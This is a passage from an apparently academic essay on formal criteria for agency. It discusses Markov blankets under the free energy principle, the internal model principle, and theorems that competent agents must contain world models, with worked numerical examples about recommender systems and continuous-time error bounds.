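In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) questioned how many systems the free energy principle covers. They studied weakly coupled linear systems with noise, which are about as simple as such systems get, and found that the theory's conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters. These parameters required a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things. Aguilera and colleagues also objected that the argument treats the change in an average state as the average of the changes, which ignores the system's history.

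Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, makes a substantial concession by accepting that these derivations are largely correct and that the version based on momentary states is unsuitable for some simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on paths would still hold. The chain suggests why paths might help, because its boundary is exact for whole paths and fails only for momentary states.

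Another defence is to accept imperfect boundaries. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems gain more variables. These blankets are "soft", meaning they may leak, and an index measures how far each is from a perfect one. By contrast, *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) gives two standard models in which sparse connections don't guarantee a blanket.

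An index of leakage could help an auditor judge how separate a system is from its users. The blanket has two further problems as a test for agency. First, Friston's theory is meant to cover every distinguishable thing, including inert ones, so having a blanket doesn't distinguish a recommender from a stone. Second, a system that keeps learning, or whose users' tastes keep drifting, may never reach the steady state that the theory assumes.

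### Agency as an internal model

In control theory, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle* for linear systems in 1976. Under this principle, a controller that brings an error to zero despite a lasting disturbance, and still does so if the system's parameters change slightly, must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

For example, the wellbeing feature from the section on equilibrium has a correction u that follows u' = −x/4, so it adds up past excesses in watch time and stays constant when there is no excess. This gives it a model of constant disturbances, so it can cancel a constant push from autoplay. It has no model of a push that grows by 0.1 every day, which is why the feature left 24 minutes of excess watch time. In a new calculation, adding a second accumulator v, with v' = x and u' = −x/4 − v/20, brings that excess to zero. To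 cancel a weekly cycle, the controller would need a part that oscillates once a week.

This theorem needs no time step and gives a definite answer. But an accumulator is a very small model, and few people would call the wellbeing feature an agent because of it. The principle also covers only disturbances to a regulated quantity, and it doesn't require the controller to model what would happen if it pursued another goal.

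Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes the principle as a formal version, for linear control, of the *good regulator theorem*. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published that theorem in 1970, claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator's policy must be deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every state would then count as a model of the world.

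### What competent agents must have learned

More recently, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, considered an agent that makes good decisions after many different interventions on its environment. They proved that one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policies alone.

The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. In a new example based on the mouse, an agent guesses where the cheese is and gets 1 for a correct guess. The cheese is normally on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter announces that the cheese will be moved to the left with probability r and will otherwise stay where it is. The best guess switches from right to left when 0.9(1 − r) = 0.5, which happens at r = 4/9. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate the original 0.9. With enough such mixtures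 of interventions, the procedure recovers the arrows and probabilities for everything that affects utility, in almost all models. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors grow in proportion to its shortfall, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows.

This result supports the idea behind the causal test for agents, since a system can't adapt well to changed consequences without information about causes. The proof covers only variables with finitely many values, loop-free graphs and a single decision that doesn't affect the environment. It therefore applies to the guessing agent, but not to the original mouse, whose choice moves it across the ice, or to a recommender whose posts change opinions.

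Richens and colleagues allow actions to change the environment. They assume finitely many states, separate time steps, fixed transition probabilities and full observation, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent must be able to pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and its success probability must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, one can estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

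√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again uses choices between two options. The agent has to try a given action in a given state many times, and its first move commits it to either at most k successes or more than k. If the true probability of success is 0.1 and there are 1,000 attempts, a competent agent switches its commitment when k is near 100. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n.

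A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent concerned only with the next state need not have a world model. Even if the agent is optimal, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

### The error bound as the time step shrinks

Richens and colleagues point out that the relative error can be very large for rare transitions. In continuous time, this affects every transition between different states, because each becomes rare over a short enough step.

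Suppose users move from a neutral opinion to a sympathetic one at a rate of 0.1 per day while a feed shows favourable content, and the feed's failure rate δ is 10%. The new calculation below applies the bound with P equal to the rate times the step length.

| Time step | P | Error bound for n = 1,001, relative to the true rate | n needed for an error bound of 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 14% | 1,000 |
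| 1 hour | 0.0042 | 73% | 27,000 |
| 1 minute | 0.00007 | 566% | 1.6 million |

As the time step shrinks, the absolute error in P shrinks more slowly than P itself. With one-minute steps, an agent that can handle 1,001 subgoals might know almost nothing about how quickly opinions change. A fixed number of subgoals covers less time when steps are shorter, so the agent becomes nearly as short-sighted as one that cares only about the next state.

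The total times in the last column are similar: a thousand one-day attempts take 1,000 days, and 1.6 million one-minute attempts take about 1,110 days. This suggests measuring competence by the total time T that the attempts take. The bound on the error in a rate λ then becomes √(2λ/(T(1 − δ))), which no longer depends on the step. This rescales the discrete bound but does not prove a theorem about continuous time. A proof would need a new definition of the goals, because subgoals refer to the next instant and continuous time has no next instant.

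Later versions of the theorem don't all rescale so well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act at random and can't fully observe their state, provided that δ is below ½. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, with an error that falls like (log n)/n. For a fixed total time, the resulting bound on a rate still grows as the steps shrink, but only logarithmically. Cifuentes warns that the result for partial observation might fail if the agent were penalised for taking longer. That warning would apply to most of the payoffs considered here, because they involve an end date or discounting.

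Nayebi replaces the worst-case assumption with a limit on *average regret*, the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses on average. Part of the error bound is proportional to this regret and doesn't shrink as n grows. With one choice of the constants in the bound, an average regret of 0.1% adds 0.0015 to the error in P. This is small compared with a daily probability of 0.1, but with one-minute steps it corresponds to an error of 2.2 per day in a rate of 0.1 per day. The bound stays useful only if the regret shrinks in proportion to the step. Nayebi also proves that, with partial observation, a competent agent's memory must distinguish between histories that require different predictions. But knowing the results of every action doesn't determine what would have happened under a different action with the same noise, a difficulty that also affects response incentives.

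The discrete theorem may apply to some continuous-time systems without dividing time into steps. If the world has finitely many states and jumps between them at random times, and the agent holds each action until the next jump, then the successive states form a discrete process. Under the theorem's other assumptions, one could recover from the agent's policy the probabilities of where each jump leads, but not how soon it comes. This doesn't work for the recommender, because an opinion driven by Brownian motion has neither jumps nor a finite number of states.
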